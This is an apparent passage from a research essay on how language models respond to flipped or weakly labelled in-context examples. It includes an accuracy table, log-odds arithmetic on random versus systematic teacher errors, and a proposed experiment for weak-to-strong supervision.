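Later training changes how readily a model follows flipped labels. Wei and colleagues found that the accuracy of instruction-tuned versions of PaLM did not fall below chance even when all the labels were flipped. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that further training on tasks with arbitrary symbols as labels restored the ability to follow flipped ones. Two chat models with similar knowledge may therefore respond differently to the same weak examples.

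Newer small models are easier to mislead than the early results suggest. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Krishna Kumar (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct eight examples with either correct or systematically changed labels.

| Task | No examples | Correct labels | All labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight data sets | 69.5% | 79.3% | 52.8% |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
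| News topics (AG News) | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |

One wrong example lowered accuracy on film reviews by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40. On duplicate questions, however, eight wrong examples raised accuracy by 31 points, presumably because the task had been unclear without them.

Krishna Kumar's main measure can't support his conclusion that small models can't adopt flipped labels, because it counts answers that are both correct and in line with the flipped labels, and no answer can be both. The accuracies look more like those of a model halfway between two rules. Bigelow and colleagues found their usual S-shaped curve when they gave the same Llama model many more examples of a task with rearranged sentiment labels, so Kumar's eight examples may have been too few. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*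 (2025) reports that models with little more than a billion parameters learned flipped labels on some tasks.

When a prompt contains incorrect examples, a language model's intermediate layers may encode a better answer than the one it outputs. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, decoded predictions from these layers. Correct and incorrect examples led to similar predictions in the early layers, but after a certain layer the predictions diverged, and accuracy with incorrect examples fell steadily. Part of the cause seems to be a set of attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that copy false labels from the earlier examples. Disabling these heads reduced the loss of accuracy. A model can copy labels in this way without inferring a concept.

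*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) provides only indirect evidence about frontier models. Adding irrelevant text before benchmark questions changed GPT-5.5's overall accuracy by at most 0.9% and GPT-5.4's by at most 2.1%. Results on individual questions changed more, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out. Weak labels are a harder test because they are relevant to the task and their mistakes may follow a pattern.

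### When a mistake becomes part of the concept

Consider a weak teacher who gets a fifth of a set of true-or-false questions wrong at random. The strong model compares an accurate speaker, who slips on 2% of questions, with a careless one, who slips on 20%. Each example favours the careless speaker by an average of

0.2 · ln(0.20/0.02) + 0.8 · ln(0.80/0.98) ≈ 0.30

in log-odds. If the careless speaker starts with a weight of 1%, it takes about 16 examples for it to become the more likely of the two. Somerstep and colleagues used at most five, which may be one reason their refined answers stayed accurate.

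So even random mistakes can become part of the concept, but a trainer can correct most of the resulting errors. The careless speaker still has an 80% chance of being right on any one question, so if the trainer samples eleven answers from the strong model and keeps the most common one, that answer is right about 99% of the time.

Now suppose the teacher always gets one kind of question wrong, such as those about negative numbers, and these make up a fifth of the set. The rival concept is a speaker with the same misconception. Each example favours the rival by about 0.78 on average (0.2 · ln(0.98/0.02)), so a rival with a starting weight of 1% overtakes the accurate speaker after only six examples. A specific misconception would probably start with less weight than general carelessness, but even from 0.01% it would need only about 12 examples. Taking the most common answer doesn't help here,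 because the strong model will repeat the same mistake in nearly every sample.

Greater capability could make this better or worse. A stronger model is better at recognising the intended task, and Burns and colleagues' largest models did well with weak labels in their prompts. But it can also answer more of the questions correctly, so it assigns a lower probability to an accurate speaker making a mistake. If that probability is only 0.2% per question, the random mistakes above add 0.74 to the log-odds of carelessness per example instead of 0.30, and carelessness becomes the likelier explanation after seven examples instead of 16. A model that can't detect a wrong answer gets no evidence about the speaker from it. The stronger model is probably also better at predicting what a mistaken speaker would say next.

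### What a direct test would measure

A direct test would measure how accurately the strong model answers new questions, before any fine-tuning, as the number of weakly labelled examples in its prompt grows from zero to perhaps 64 or more. It would use three sets of examples: one with correct labels, one with random errors and one with systematic errors. The last two should have the same share of wrong labels.

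A trainer could separate the two kinds of error in a real weak model by sampling each question several times and checking which wrong answers recur. The three sets should also match in wording and layout. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) reports that rewording correctly labelled film reviews lowered accuracy, sometimes below what the model scored without examples.

If the strong model treats mistakes as noise, its accuracy should hold steady or rise with all three sets of examples. If it picks up a misconception, its accuracy should fall when the examples contain systematic errors, mainly on the kind of question the weak model gets wrong. If accuracy falls on all questions, and random errors lower it too, that would suggest general carelessness. The test also has to score the wanted behaviour, such as the pirate voice, because a model that ignored the examples would also keep its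 accuracy.
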